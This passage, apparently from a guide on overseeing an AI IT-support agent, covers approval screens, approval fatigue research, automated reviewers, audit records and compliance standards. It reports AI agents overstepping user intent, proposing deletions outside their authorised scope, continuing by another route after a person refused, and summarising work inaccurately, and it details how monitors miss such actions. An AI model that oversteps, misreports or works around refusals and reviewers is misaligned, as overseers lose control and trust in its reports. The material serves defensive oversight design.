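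The experiment also assumed that the statements on the screen were correct. Hossain and colleagues tested separately whether their monitor could find violations itself. It flagged 107 of 120, missed seven and couldn't judge six, and it raised five false alarms in 120 legitimate cases. A reviewer might well trust a confidently worded screen that omits the one relevant fact, and the researchers recommend testing this next.

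The monitor did much worse when it didn't have the user's own restriction to compare actions with. It caught only 30 of 80 violations spread over several steps, down from 69, and false alarms tripled. A general warning that "this action is sensitive" is therefore a weak substitute for the client's actual limits.

### Two requests for one script

The invented bookkeeper's laptop is full again, and the agent proposes the script that empties both folders. A poor request would look like this:

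> **The AI agent wants to run a script on BK-LAPTOP-17**
>
> Purpose: free up disk space
>
> `Remove-Item C:\Temp\*,C:\Export_old\* -Recurse -Force; Get-PSDrive C`
>
> ☐ Approve ☐ Always approve disk clean-ups ☐ Deny

Everything in the approval request is accurate. A technician who knows PowerShell can work out that the script deletes the contents of two folders, skips the recycle bin and then reports the free space. But she has to notice the second folder in the middle of the line, and nothing suggests that it matters. The agent wrote the stated purpose without any information about the folder.

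The invented provider's gate sends this request for the same script:

> **Permanently delete 95 GB from one laptop?**
>
> **Effect.** The script would delete everything in two folders. Nobody could restore the files from the recycle bin.
>
> - C:\Temp: 41,200 files, 60 GB. Temporary folder.
> - C:\Export_old: 1,310 files, 35 GB. **Not a temporary folder.** The largest file is "Yearend_2025.bak".
>
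> **Rule for this client.** "Permanently deleting anything outside a temporary folder" waits for a technician and the client's contact.
>
> **Backup.** We found no backup of C:\Export_old.
>
> **Not known.** Whether anyone, or any program, still needs C:\Export_old.
>
> **Ticket.** The bookkeeper reported at 10:42 that her laptop won't save anything. So far the agent has only read information. [Show each step]
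>
> **Agent's reason, unchecked.** "Both folders contain temporary or outdated files."
>
> **If approved.** The script runs once, as System, on BK-LAPTOP-17 only. This request lapses at 11:50. [Show full script]
>
> ☐ Refuse ☐ Refuse and ask for a version without C:\Export_old ☐ Ask the client's contact ☐ Approve (locked until the contact agrees)

The gate gathers the facts itself by listing the two folders and looking up the client's rule and backups. The agent supplies only its reason, which is labeled so that the technician knows not to rely on it. She can still read the script, but she doesn't have to work out its effect from the code.

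If she chooses the version without "Export_old", the gate treats the revised script as a new action. It stores the script, checks its effect and sends her another request. She may find this tedious for such a small change, but otherwise she would be approving an edit she hadn't seen.

The gate can describe this script because the script names its folders. A longer script might choose folders as it runs. PowerShell's `-WhatIf` option lists what many commands would do without running them, but not every command supports it. When the gate can't determine the effect, the request must begin with "Effect unknown", and the technician should normally refuse and ask the agent for a simpler script. The provider also tells the agent to write full folder names. The agent may ignore this instruction, but the result would be another refusal rather than a lost folder.

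A routine change needs much less detail. When a laptop is the third that day to get the same power setting, the request can be two lines long, giving the old and new settings and the names of the two laptops already changed.

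## Keeping review effective when requests are many

In the experiment that compared four layouts for approval requests, reviewers who saw the linked account took a median of 33.2 seconds per decision. The invented provider's requests resemble that layout, so the provider can use this figure to estimate how much of its technicians' time each possible rule would take.

| What waits for a technician | Requests a day | Reviewing time a day |
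|---|---|---|
| Everything the AI agent proposes | 400 | 3 hours 41 minutes |
| Every change | 100 | 55 minutes |
| Only changes that are hard to undo | 20 | 11 minutes |

A few very slow reviews would raise these totals, because a median doesn't reflect how slow the slowest ones are. Even so, one technician could get through all 400 requests in about half a working day, though she may no longer be reading them by the end. If one proposal in 200 is harmful, as the provider's cost estimate assumed, she could review 20 serious changes a day for two working weeks and see only one that she should refuse.

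Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when people face many approval requests. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approvals become a formality, the agent is more autonomous in practice than the policy specifies.

### Anthropic's usage data and experiment

Anthropic published its evidence on approval fatigue in August, when it announced Claude Code's new default. Users approved 97% of permission prompts for individual actions but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Anthropic also reported that 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

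Most prompts concern safe commands, so an approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that people are careless. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of the actions it checks. The gap between approval rates for prompts and plans is also hard to interpret, because a user may reject a safe plan in favour of a different approach.

Anthropic's experiment is more direct. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. Anthropic's automated reviewer, the classifier behind auto mode, judged the same commands.

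| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 13.6% of the commands, while the automated reviewer blocked 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but the automated reviewer's rate did not change with session length.

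Fatigue explains only part of the failure, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. In the layout experiment, people who saw only a short description refused 45% of unsafe requests. That test was easier in some ways, since half the requests were unsafe and reviewing them was the only task. Anthropic's testers were also trying to code, which is closer to how a busy technician handles requests.

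The study's design limits what a provider can conclude from it. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a wrong approval couldn't hurt their own code. A technician's own files aren't at risk either, but she knows the client and has to answer to them when something disappears. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the command at random, and testers who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking through quickly from the start.

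The experiment also didn't measure how often the automated reviewer blocks safe commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports both kinds of error. The reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by the company's employees, and it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted.

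Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June. Among sessions its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those approved manually contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Neither figure is the rate of harm in ordinary use, because the comparison left out unflagged sessions. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

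Two outside companies tested auto mode against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, and the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material the agent would read, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. These outside tests are useful because Anthropic sells the product and benefits if customers let it run longer. However, they provide little evidence about an honest agent that misjudges a folder, which is the invented provider's usual problem.

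### How practitioners decide

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners how they handle permission requests. They interviewed 18 people between June and August and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

Just under half of the 107 respondents said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth approve by default. About three-quarters look more closely when an agent asks to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. Nearly everyone was more willing to grant read-only access. More than half (56%) would never give an agent root access, yet the invented provider's agent does everything under an equally powerful account.

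These shortcuts are sensible, but the one about unexpected requests would not have saved the bookkeeper's files, because a technician expects a script that empties folders when a laptop's disk is full.

People also pay less attention as requests become familiar. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but kept seeing similar requests and said, "after that, I stopped caring". Another often approves requests without much thought because they are rushing to deliver something. In the survey, a third of respondents said they had become less careful over time, and the true share may be higher, since people don't always notice this in themselves.

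Salerno and colleagues conclude that a tool shouldn't treat repeated approval as a stable preference. Someone who has clicked "allow" 50 times may want the 51st action to run, or may be tired or in a hurry. Some permission systems use past decisions to predict future ones, and a system that learned from a tired technician would turn her inattention into a standing rule. The invented provider's service manager could make the same mistake if she stopped requiring approval for clean-ups because 50 had been approved, without first checking what those scripts deleted.

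A refusal can be ambiguous too. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route was consistent with the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. The invented provider has added a button for this. If a technician chooses "Refuse any deletion of this folder", the gate applies that refusal to every later script on the ticket.

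The study relies on what volunteers said about themselves, and developers usually know their own files better than a technician knows a client's. A larger survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), found a similar lack of close reading among 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The share was 67% among the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A provider therefore can't assume that a technician who checks code carefully will also check approval requests carefully.

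Warning people about accidents may not help much either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users could both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. The survey can't show what caused the difference.

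Attention can also decline over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents submitted to public GitHub projects. Over seven months and 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Approvals of code written by people in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Some of the extra approvals may have been right, because the agents could have improved and the study didn't measure the code's quality directly. But the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to have the largest drop in comments.

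### The case for automated review

Anthropic argues that people who face dozens or hundreds of prompts a day will stop reading them or switch them off, so software that checks every action with the same care will protect them better. In auto mode, reading files and editing those inside the project need no review. Most other actions go to an automated reviewer. Its fast first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

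OpenAI built a similar reviewer for Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions from inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the agent's sandbox and needed no review by a person or an AI model. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found another way in four of those seven cases and asked the user in three, so a person answered three requests instead of 720. In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it does not guarantee security.

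Gomes and McPeak, writing for the coding tool Cursor, also argue that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts. All three companies sell coding agents that are more useful when they interrupt less, but Salerno and colleagues, who had no product to sell, found the same fatigue.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sees the same problem but puts a different remedy first. Its *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, which a principal security engineer co-wrote in April, warns that requiring approval for everything makes approval reflexive and shifts liability to "humans who have been placed in a position to fail". AWS would keep human approval for high-consequence decisions, such as changing valuable production data, and drop it for routine, low-risk ones. But it wants fixed rules outside the AI model to set the limits first, as the invented provider's gate does, though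 it says specialised AI agents might take over some of this work later.

### Recognising danger and knowing what the client allows

An automated reviewer can recognise a dangerous command without knowing whether a particular client allows it. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested this with Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, each of which has its own automated reviewer. The agents did 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files, which resemble a provider's daily work. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but didn't say whose. The agent proposed deleting another person's files, and the reviewer approved.

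Claude Code's reviewer approved 13 of 24 actions that went beyond what the task allowed, Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35, and Codex's approved 78 of 84. These results can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 89% because the two tests measured different things. Anthropic's testers and its reviewer saw clearly dangerous commands. Yang and colleagues used ordinary commands aimed at the wrong target, and in 132 of the 143 cases, neither the request nor anything the agent had read contained the rule that made the target wrong.

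Stronger AI models didn't solve this. With a stronger model, Codex's reviewer approved 82 of the 84 actions, compared with 77 when the researchers repeated the test with the usual model. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model declined to answer at the second stage, which the product treats as a block. With the stronger model, Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

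Stating the rules helped far more. The researchers added a sentence to each request stating the relevant rule, for example that the agent could delete only one person's files in one project. The three reviewers then missed between 8% and 26% of the same actions, down from between 67% and 92%, and blocked fewer legitimate ones. When the agents repeated the tasks with the rules in their instructions, they proposed nothing that broke the rules in any of the 384 runs.

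The benchmark's requests were deliberately ambiguous, so its high miss rates don't describe everyday use. The improvement may also be larger than a provider would get, because the researchers took the added rules from the answer key, and a client's folders have no answer key. The invented provider can add a rule that permanent deletions outside temporary folders need the client's agreement, but nobody had recorded that "Export_old" held the year-end files.

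A reviewer that has the rules may still give them too little weight. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only medium in risk, and approved 16 of them. In its reasons, it mostly mentioned that the action was small or reversible. But if a client forbids changes during opening hours, small changes are forbidden too. Anthropic found a related weakness in its own reviewer, which in most of the misses it examined had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that something the user had said covered the action.

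Permission can also change while the action stays the same. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) gives the example of a refund that an agent may issue under an active delegation but not after someone has revoked it. Similarly, a script that a client had allowed is forbidden once the client withdraws consent. Checking the provider's records is a better way to settle whether permission still holds than relying on a person's or an AI's judgement.

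Greater accuracy wouldn't give an automated reviewer the authority to approve actions. It might correctly predict that the client would agree to a deletion, but the client still hasn't agreed. It can approve an action only if the client has already accepted a rule that lets software approve that kind of action. A technician's authority also comes from the client, and she may know no more about a folder than the software does. But she can phone the client to ask, and she has to explain her decision afterwards. Software could send the question too, but someone at the client would still have to answer it.

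Anthropic still advises personal review of high-stakes production changes, and wrote in its earlier post that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". A client's server counts as production infrastructure, as does a bookkeeper's laptop at the end of the tax year.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Evidence for it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
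| Fewer requests | Anthropic's testers refused more commands early in a session | More actions run without anyone seeing them first |
| Approval of plans | Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but 3% of single requests | A plan can leave out the harmful step |
| A limit per reviewer | Indirect: refusals were lowest after 50 prompts | The right number is a guess |
| Rotation | Yu and colleagues recommend it but haven't tested it | The next reviewer may not know the client |
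| Automated review before human review | Anthropic's reviewer blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands | It misses breaches of rules that nobody has stated |

The provider has already made the largest cut in requests, from 400 a day to about 20. Cutting further would mean letting some scripts run unread, which it has promised not to do. Having fewer requests also doesn't guarantee that people will read the ones that remain. In Yan's comparison, people approved slightly more of the overreach when a model had already handled some of the requests.

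The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage with them, but not that they find the dangerous parts. It is therefore no reason for the provider to let a technician who has approved a plan skip reviewing the scripts.

**A limit per reviewer.** Twenty requests on an ordinary day shouldn't exhaust anyone, but requests may arrive in bursts. If a faulty update fills the disks of 100 laptops in one morning, the agent might propose 100 clean-up scripts. Reading them would take 55 minutes without a break, and most would look the same. The provider therefore allows each technician 25 reviews a day, half the number after which Anthropic's testers did worst. If more than ten similar requests arrive within an hour, the gate stops accepting them and alerts the service manager, because by then someone should be investigating the cause.

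Requests above the limit go to a colleague or lapse. The service manager can't raise the limit on a busy day, because that is when the limit matters most.

**Rotation.** Yu and colleagues suggest limiting the share of an agent's work that any one person reviews, and having someone else check long runs of approvals. Rotation conflicts with the provider's practice of sending requests to a technician who knows the client. As a compromise, each client has two such technicians, who alternate weekly. Both still review every other week, so this may slow the decline that Yu and colleagues found but not stop it.

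**Automated review before human review.** Human review adds to automated review only if it catches what the automated reviewer misses. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers refused 15% of the commands that the automated reviewer had blocked but only 5% of those it had allowed. Adding the testers' refusals to the automated blocks would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. A rested technician who can see which files would be deleted should add more than that, especially if she knows the client.

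In the provider's cost estimate, a technician using the linked account reduces the expected loss on a serious change from $100 to about $24. An automated reviewer that missed 17% of harmful proposals would reduce it to $17 by itself. Using both would reduce it to about $4 if their mistakes were unrelated, but only to $17 if the technician caught nothing that the automated reviewer had missed. The true figure is probably between $4 and $17. The 17% miss rate comes from Anthropic's 52 coding cases and would be too low for a reviewer that didn't have the client's rules.

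Automated review also makes the technician's job more monotonous. If there are 20 serious changes a day and one proposal in 200 is harmful, a harmful one would get past the software only about every 59 working days, after she had seen well over a thousand good requests in a row. Labeling each request "automated check passed" would give her even less reason to read it.

### The invented provider's order of review

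The provider combines these remedies in the following order:

1. The gate applies the fixed rules, including the client's limits and any withdrawal of consent. No AI model can override a refusal at this step.
2. An automated reviewer checks every remaining change. It receives the client's rules and the facts that the gate has gathered about the target, but not the agent's reasons. It can refuse an action or add a warning. It can't approve anything that has to wait for a person.
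3. A technician decides on the serious changes. She sees any warning, but no label tells her that the software found nothing wrong.
4. After three refusals on one ticket, the agent stops and a technician takes over the repair.

Facts about the target matter in the second step. Yang and colleagues found that when a command identified a job only by its number, reviewers given the rules missed 60% of the forbidden cancellations without the agent's earlier results and 4% with them. Anthropic withholds such results from its reviewer because they may contain planted instructions. The provider's gate passes on only specific facts, such as a folder's location and size, which reduces that risk without removing it.

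The automated reviewer is probably most useful for the 80 routine changes a day, nearly all of which run without a technician reading them. If it caught 83% of the harmful changes, and each would have caused a $50 loss, it would prevent about $17 in losses a day. It needs no new consent, because it can only stop actions the client has already permitted. But if another company runs the reviewing model, the provider may need authorisation before sending it clients' file names.

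For the bookkeeper's script, the automated reviewer could check "Export_old" against the client's rule on permanent deletions and add a warning, making the technician less likely to overlook the second folder. If the bookkeeper had kept her year-end files in C:\Temp, though, the software and the technician would probably both have approved the script, and she would have needed a backup to recover the files.

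## Recording approvals and checking that they work

Suppose the bookkeeper's firm in the invented example finds a folder missing from a laptop in January 2028 and asks its provider what happened in February 2027. The technician has left, and nobody else remembers the ticket. The provider needs a record that shows an outsider who approved which action, for which client, under which consent and on what evidence, and what the action did.

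### A completed record

When the AI agent proposed emptying both folders, the technician refused and asked for a version without "Export_old". The table shows the record of the revised script. The provider and every detail in the table are invented.

| Field | Entry | Where the entry comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Record | 2027-02-09-0114; follows 0113, a refusal on the same ticket | Gate |
| Client and machine | The bookkeeper's firm; BK-LAPTOP-17 | Gate |
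| Origin | Bookkeeper's ticket, 10:42: laptop won't save anything | Ticketing system |
| Proposed by | Ticket agent, with the version of its AI model | Gate |
| Action | The full script, which permanently deletes everything in C:\Temp, and its fingerprint | Gate |
| Account | System | Remote management tool |
| Consent | Director's "yes" of 11 January 2027 to version 2 of the capability sheet; ends 11 January 2028 | Consent list |
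| Rule | "Every script waits for a technician", version 3 of the rules | Gate |
| Evidence | Copy of the request as displayed: 41,200 files, 60 GB, temporary folder, no recycle bin | Gate |
| Approver | The technician's name; she didn't request the script | Her own sign-in |
| Decision | Opened at 10:56:04, approved at 10:56:41 | Gate |
| Execution | Started at 10:56:44, ended at 10:57:20; same fingerprint | Remote management tool |
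| Result | 59 GB freed; 212 files in use remained; C:\Export_old still has 1,310 files | Gate, which listed both folders again |
| Later events | No complaint or repair by 9 March | Service manager |

The fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from the script's text. Changing a single character changes the code, so matching fingerprints show that the laptop ran the script the technician approved.

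A provider could easily leave out the evidence the technician was shown. A name and a time show that someone clicked "approve", but an outsider also needs to know whether the technician ignored a warning or never saw one. The gate stores a copy of the request because nobody can reconstruct it later from a laptop whose files have changed. The consent and rule entries include version numbers for the same reason.

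Refused and expired requests get full records too. About 380 actions a day run without approval, and these need only a short entry with the client, the machine, the action, the rule that permitted it and the result. To test the records, the service manager occasionally gives one to a colleague who didn't work on the ticket and asks them what happened.

### Why the agent's own account is not enough

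The AI agent might have summed up this job as "cleared the temporary files, no problems". That would have been nearly true but would have left out the 212 remaining files and the refused first attempt. Other accounts are false, as some were in the file-damage reports that Zhong and colleagues collected.

Success messages from ordinary software can also be wrong. Thareja and colleagues describe a recurring fault on their scientific computing platform in which a build reported success but produced an empty container (a package of the software a job needs). The invented provider's gate therefore lists the folders again after the script has run.

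One platform combines two sets of records that the AI agent doesn't write. A workflow database records each job and what it produced, and the scheduler records which jobs are waiting, running or stuck, and why. When the agent explains a failure, a scientist can check the explanation against a specific event in these records.

A provider should not copy the platform's practice of running an agent's jobs under the user's identity, because the provider's log would then not show whether the technician wrote a script herself or approved one that the agent wrote. The invented provider therefore gives the agent its own identity and records the approver separately. The platform's practice makes sense for a scientist who is responsible for their own experiment.

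The remote management tool's log isn't enough either, because it doesn't include the consent or a copy of the request, so the record has to combine entries from several systems. The provider stores the combined record where the agent, the technicians and the service manager can add entries but can't change or delete them.

### What the standards require of change records

NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a catalogue of security controls called SP 800-53. Its control CM-3 covers changes to a system's configuration. FedRAMP's *Configuration Management*, from the US government's programme for approving cloud services, reproduces the text. The organisation must:

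- decide which types of change it will control
- review each proposed change and approve or disapprove it, with explicit consideration of security and privacy
- document the decision and carry out the approved changes
- keep records of the changes for a period it chooses
- monitor and review this work, and oversee it through a designated body.

NIST's explanatory text, quoted in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3*, extends the control to unscheduled and unauthorised changes. But the basic control doesn't require software that blocks a change until someone approves it. Enhancement CM-3(1) does, but FedRAMP includes it only in its most demanding baseline. Another enhancement, CM-3(7), requires the organisation to look for unauthorised changes, but FedRAMP includes it in none of its baselines. An organisation could therefore comply with the basic control even if nothing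 stops unapproved changes from going ahead.

The text also leaves the contents of a record fairly open. *CM-3*, the version used by Tarleton State University in Texas, requires records to include the approval decision, a date and timeframe for the change, and the result.

ISO/IEC 27001:2022, the international standard for managing information security, covers this much more briefly. Control 8.32 requires an organisation to use change management procedures for changes to its information systems and processing facilities. It doesn't list what a record must contain, but the companion guidance, ISO/IEC 27002, recommends recording assessment, authorisation, testing and implementation. Open Security Architecture's *CM-03 Configuration Change Control* maps an earlier wording of the NIST control to 8.32, so a provider can reasonably use one set of records for both.

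In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant examines a service company's controls. *SOC 2 Academy* (Kirkpatrick, 2019) quotes the change-management criterion, CC8.1, which requires steps that include authorising, documenting, testing, approving and implementing changes to infrastructure, data, software and procedures. The word "data" is useful to clients because deleting a folder changes data even if no setting changes.

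Accountants also consider "points of focus", which explain the criterion. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) describes two that the American accountants' institute added for change management, one on software patches and one on resilience. The compliance company Hicomply lists an older one, which is to authorise changes before development. This fits poorly with an agent that writes a script in seconds, because a technician can't judge the script until it exists, though she can still approve it before it runs.

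None of the three texts mentions a client's consent, the screen the approver saw or how long she looked at it. A SOC 2 report covers only the system the provider described to its accountant. A client that receives one should check whether the description includes the AI agent and the clients' machines, because it might cover only the provider's own office.

### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU AI Act's rules on logging and human oversight apply only to "high-risk" systems. Such a system must be able to record events automatically (Article 12), and people must be able to oversee it and stop it (Article 14). Under Article 26, the company using the system, which the Act calls the "deployer", must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The invented provider would normally be a deployer,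 because the Act uses "provider" to mean the vendor.

These rules are not yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2026 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment and critical infrastructure. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. A high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

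The technical standards are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out.

Most IT support tools will probably never be classed as high-risk. In critical infrastructure, only "safety components" count as high-risk, a condition that McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes as narrow. The new regulation excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, service efficiency or automation. The European Commission gives AI for managing trouble tickets as an example of a system with no direct safety function, even in critical digital infrastructure.

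That example is about managing tickets, but the invented agent can also run any script as System. Under the new regulation, a system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, even if its purpose is convenience. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the example of software that makes a gas boiler more efficient but could cause a fire if it failed. If one of the provider's clients were a water company, an agent with access to the computers that control its pumps might also count as a safety component. The provider should keep the agent off those computers and get legal advice before giving it access.

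William Fry also reports that the Commission's draft guidelines treat an agent's linked actions as one system. A vendor couldn't avoid the rules by splitting diagnosis and repair between two agents, or by adding a disclaimer while its marketing promoted high-risk uses.

A ticketing tool could also become high-risk because of how it is used to manage technicians. Under the employment category, McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* includes AI that allocates tasks based on people's behaviour or traits, or that monitors and evaluates workers. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) gives the example of assigning shifts to the most punctual staff. Sending difficult tickets to the technician with the best record might also qualify. The invented provider assigns requests based on technicians' knowledge of the client, so the case for classifying its tool as high-risk is weaker. The case would be stronger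 if the provider used AI to score technicians from their approval records.

Another duty already applies to tools that are not high-risk. If an AI tool interacts directly with people, its vendor must design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, confirms that the postponement doesn't cover this duty. A bookkeeper in the EU who reports a full disk by chat should therefore know that an AI agent is answering.

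### Five checks on the gate

Approval records can be complete even if the approval step never stops anything. At the hypothetical provider, a colleague who is not one of the approvers runs five checks every quarter. Suppose the first quarter had 60 working days, about 24,000 proposals and 1,200 requests for approval.

| Check | Result | What the provider did |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of decision times | Median 34 seconds, but 6 seconds for one technician on Friday afternoons | Found that she was also answering the phone, and gave that to someone else |
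| Refusal rates by tier | 26 of 1,140 requests for a technician alone; 5 of 60 that also needed the client | Nothing on this evidence alone |
| Actions with no matching approval or permitting rule | 3 | Found that a technician had borrowed one of the gate's keys for a test, and replaced the key |
| Approvals outside a client's consent | 1 script, which ran at 18:04 for a client whose hours end at 18:00 | Changed the gate to check the time again just before running a script |
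| Test requests | 30 of 30 refused | Wrote new ones for the next quarter |

**Decision time** starts when the technician opens the request, since the time before that shows only how busy she was. The spread of decision times is more informative than the median, because a 60-line script should take longer to review than a two-line one. If both take four seconds, the technician probably isn't reading them.

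A slow decision doesn't prove that the technician read the request, because she may have left the window open while doing something else. The provider sets no minimum time because technicians would soon learn to wait for it to pass before clicking.

A low refusal rate doesn't show whether a technician reviews requests carefully or approves everything. If one request in 200 is harmful, a perfect reviewer who receives 400 requests a month would refuse two on average, or 0.5%, while someone who never reads them would refuse none. The chance that all 400 are harmless is 0.995^400, or about 13%, so in roughly one month out of seven both would correctly approve everything.

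A high refusal rate is also hard to interpret, because the agent may be proposing worse scripts or the technician may be refusing good ones. Refusal rates for particular kinds of request are more useful. For example, if technicians approve most requests that begin "Effect unknown", the approval gate has a problem whatever the overall rate.

The check for actions with no matching approval has to start from the remote management tool's log, because an action that bypassed the gate would not appear in the gate's list of approvals. Each script that ran needs its own approval with the same fingerprint, machine and client. Routine actions need a rule that permitted them at the time. Even one unmatched action calls for an explanation.

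The check can miss an agent that uses a technician's account, because technicians also run their own scripts. Each quarter, the colleague therefore picks 20 scripts run from technicians' accounts and asks the technicians whether they ran them.

**Approvals outside consent.** The colleague compares each action with the client's consent as it stood when the action ran, because the client may have changed its limits since then. For the ten clients with no consent on file, any action by the agent counts as a failure, even if a technician read it carefully and it did no harm.

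### Test requests that can never run

The other four checks use technicians' past decisions and don't show how often a technician would catch a harmful request. To measure that, the provider must know which requests are harmful, so it writes some harmful ones itself.

The service manager prepares a test request that a careful technician should refuse. For example, its script might clean up three temporary folders and, partway through, a folder of scanned contracts. The gate displays the test among the ordinary requests, but the test is only text, so the gate has no stored action to run and creates no key. Before the first test, the provider deliberately approves a test request aimed at its own spare laptop and confirms that nothing reaches the machine.

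After the technician decides, the gate shows her that the request was a test. If she chooses "Ask the client's contact", the gate records the test as caught and shows her the notice before sending any message, so the client never gets a puzzling question about its contracts. Technicians know that there are tests but not when one will come.

Suppose they refuse all 30 tests. If m is the share of harmful requests that they miss, the chance of refusing all 30 is (1 − m)^30. The highest miss rate that is still consistent with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

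(1 − m)^30 = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%.

A team that misses nearly one harmful request in ten would still get a perfect score 5% of the time. Dividing three by the number of tests gives a rough estimate of that miss rate.

| Tests, all refused | The true miss rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

If the technicians had approved one of the 30, the limit would rise to about 15%.

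Thirty refusals in 30 tests are still useful evidence. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people using the best layout missed 24.2% of harmful requests. A team with that miss rate would refuse all 30 tests only about once in 4,000 attempts. At 20 serious changes a day, it would let a harmful one through about every 41 working days, compared with about every 105 for a team that missed 9.5%.

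The result is weak evidence about any one person. If six technicians each refuse five tests, any one of them could still miss up to 45% of such tests. The provider therefore uses the tests to judge the approval gate and doesn't rank its staff by them.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real mistakes and that technicians don't recognise them as tests. A script that deletes the whole Windows folder is too easy to spot. If every test hides an extra folder in the script, technicians will learn to look for extra folders and may miss a script aimed at the wrong client's laptop. The provider therefore varies the tests and bases some on mistakes from its own incident reports. A technician who refused everything would score perfectly on the tests, so the service manager rereads a sample of refused real requests to check whether they were safe.

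Thirty tests a quarter, or one every two working days, take about 17 minutes of reviewing time in total. The tests also increase the share of requests that should be refused, which may help technicians stay alert. If so, the measured miss rate holds only while the tests continue.

### Client data in the logs, and records nobody uses

A log of approvals can itself become sensitive. The invented provider's log holds scripts, folder names and file names from 30 clients in one place. A file name such as "Redundancies_March.xlsx" can reveal confidential information to someone who never opens the file.

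Thareja and colleagues' platform separates usage figures from content. It always keeps counts, durations and a record of each failed run. It keeps prompts, replies and the details of tool calls, including shell commands, only for users who have opted in. If the software can't read a user's choice, it assumes the user has not opted in.

A provider has to record the commands, because they are what the technician approved. It can limit what else it records. The invented provider records the number and size of files and includes a file's name only if the technician saw it in the request. It deletes screenshots after 30 days, keeps each client's records separate and limits who may read them. It keeps the records themselves for 18 months, because the bookkeeper's firm might not look for its year-end files until the following year.

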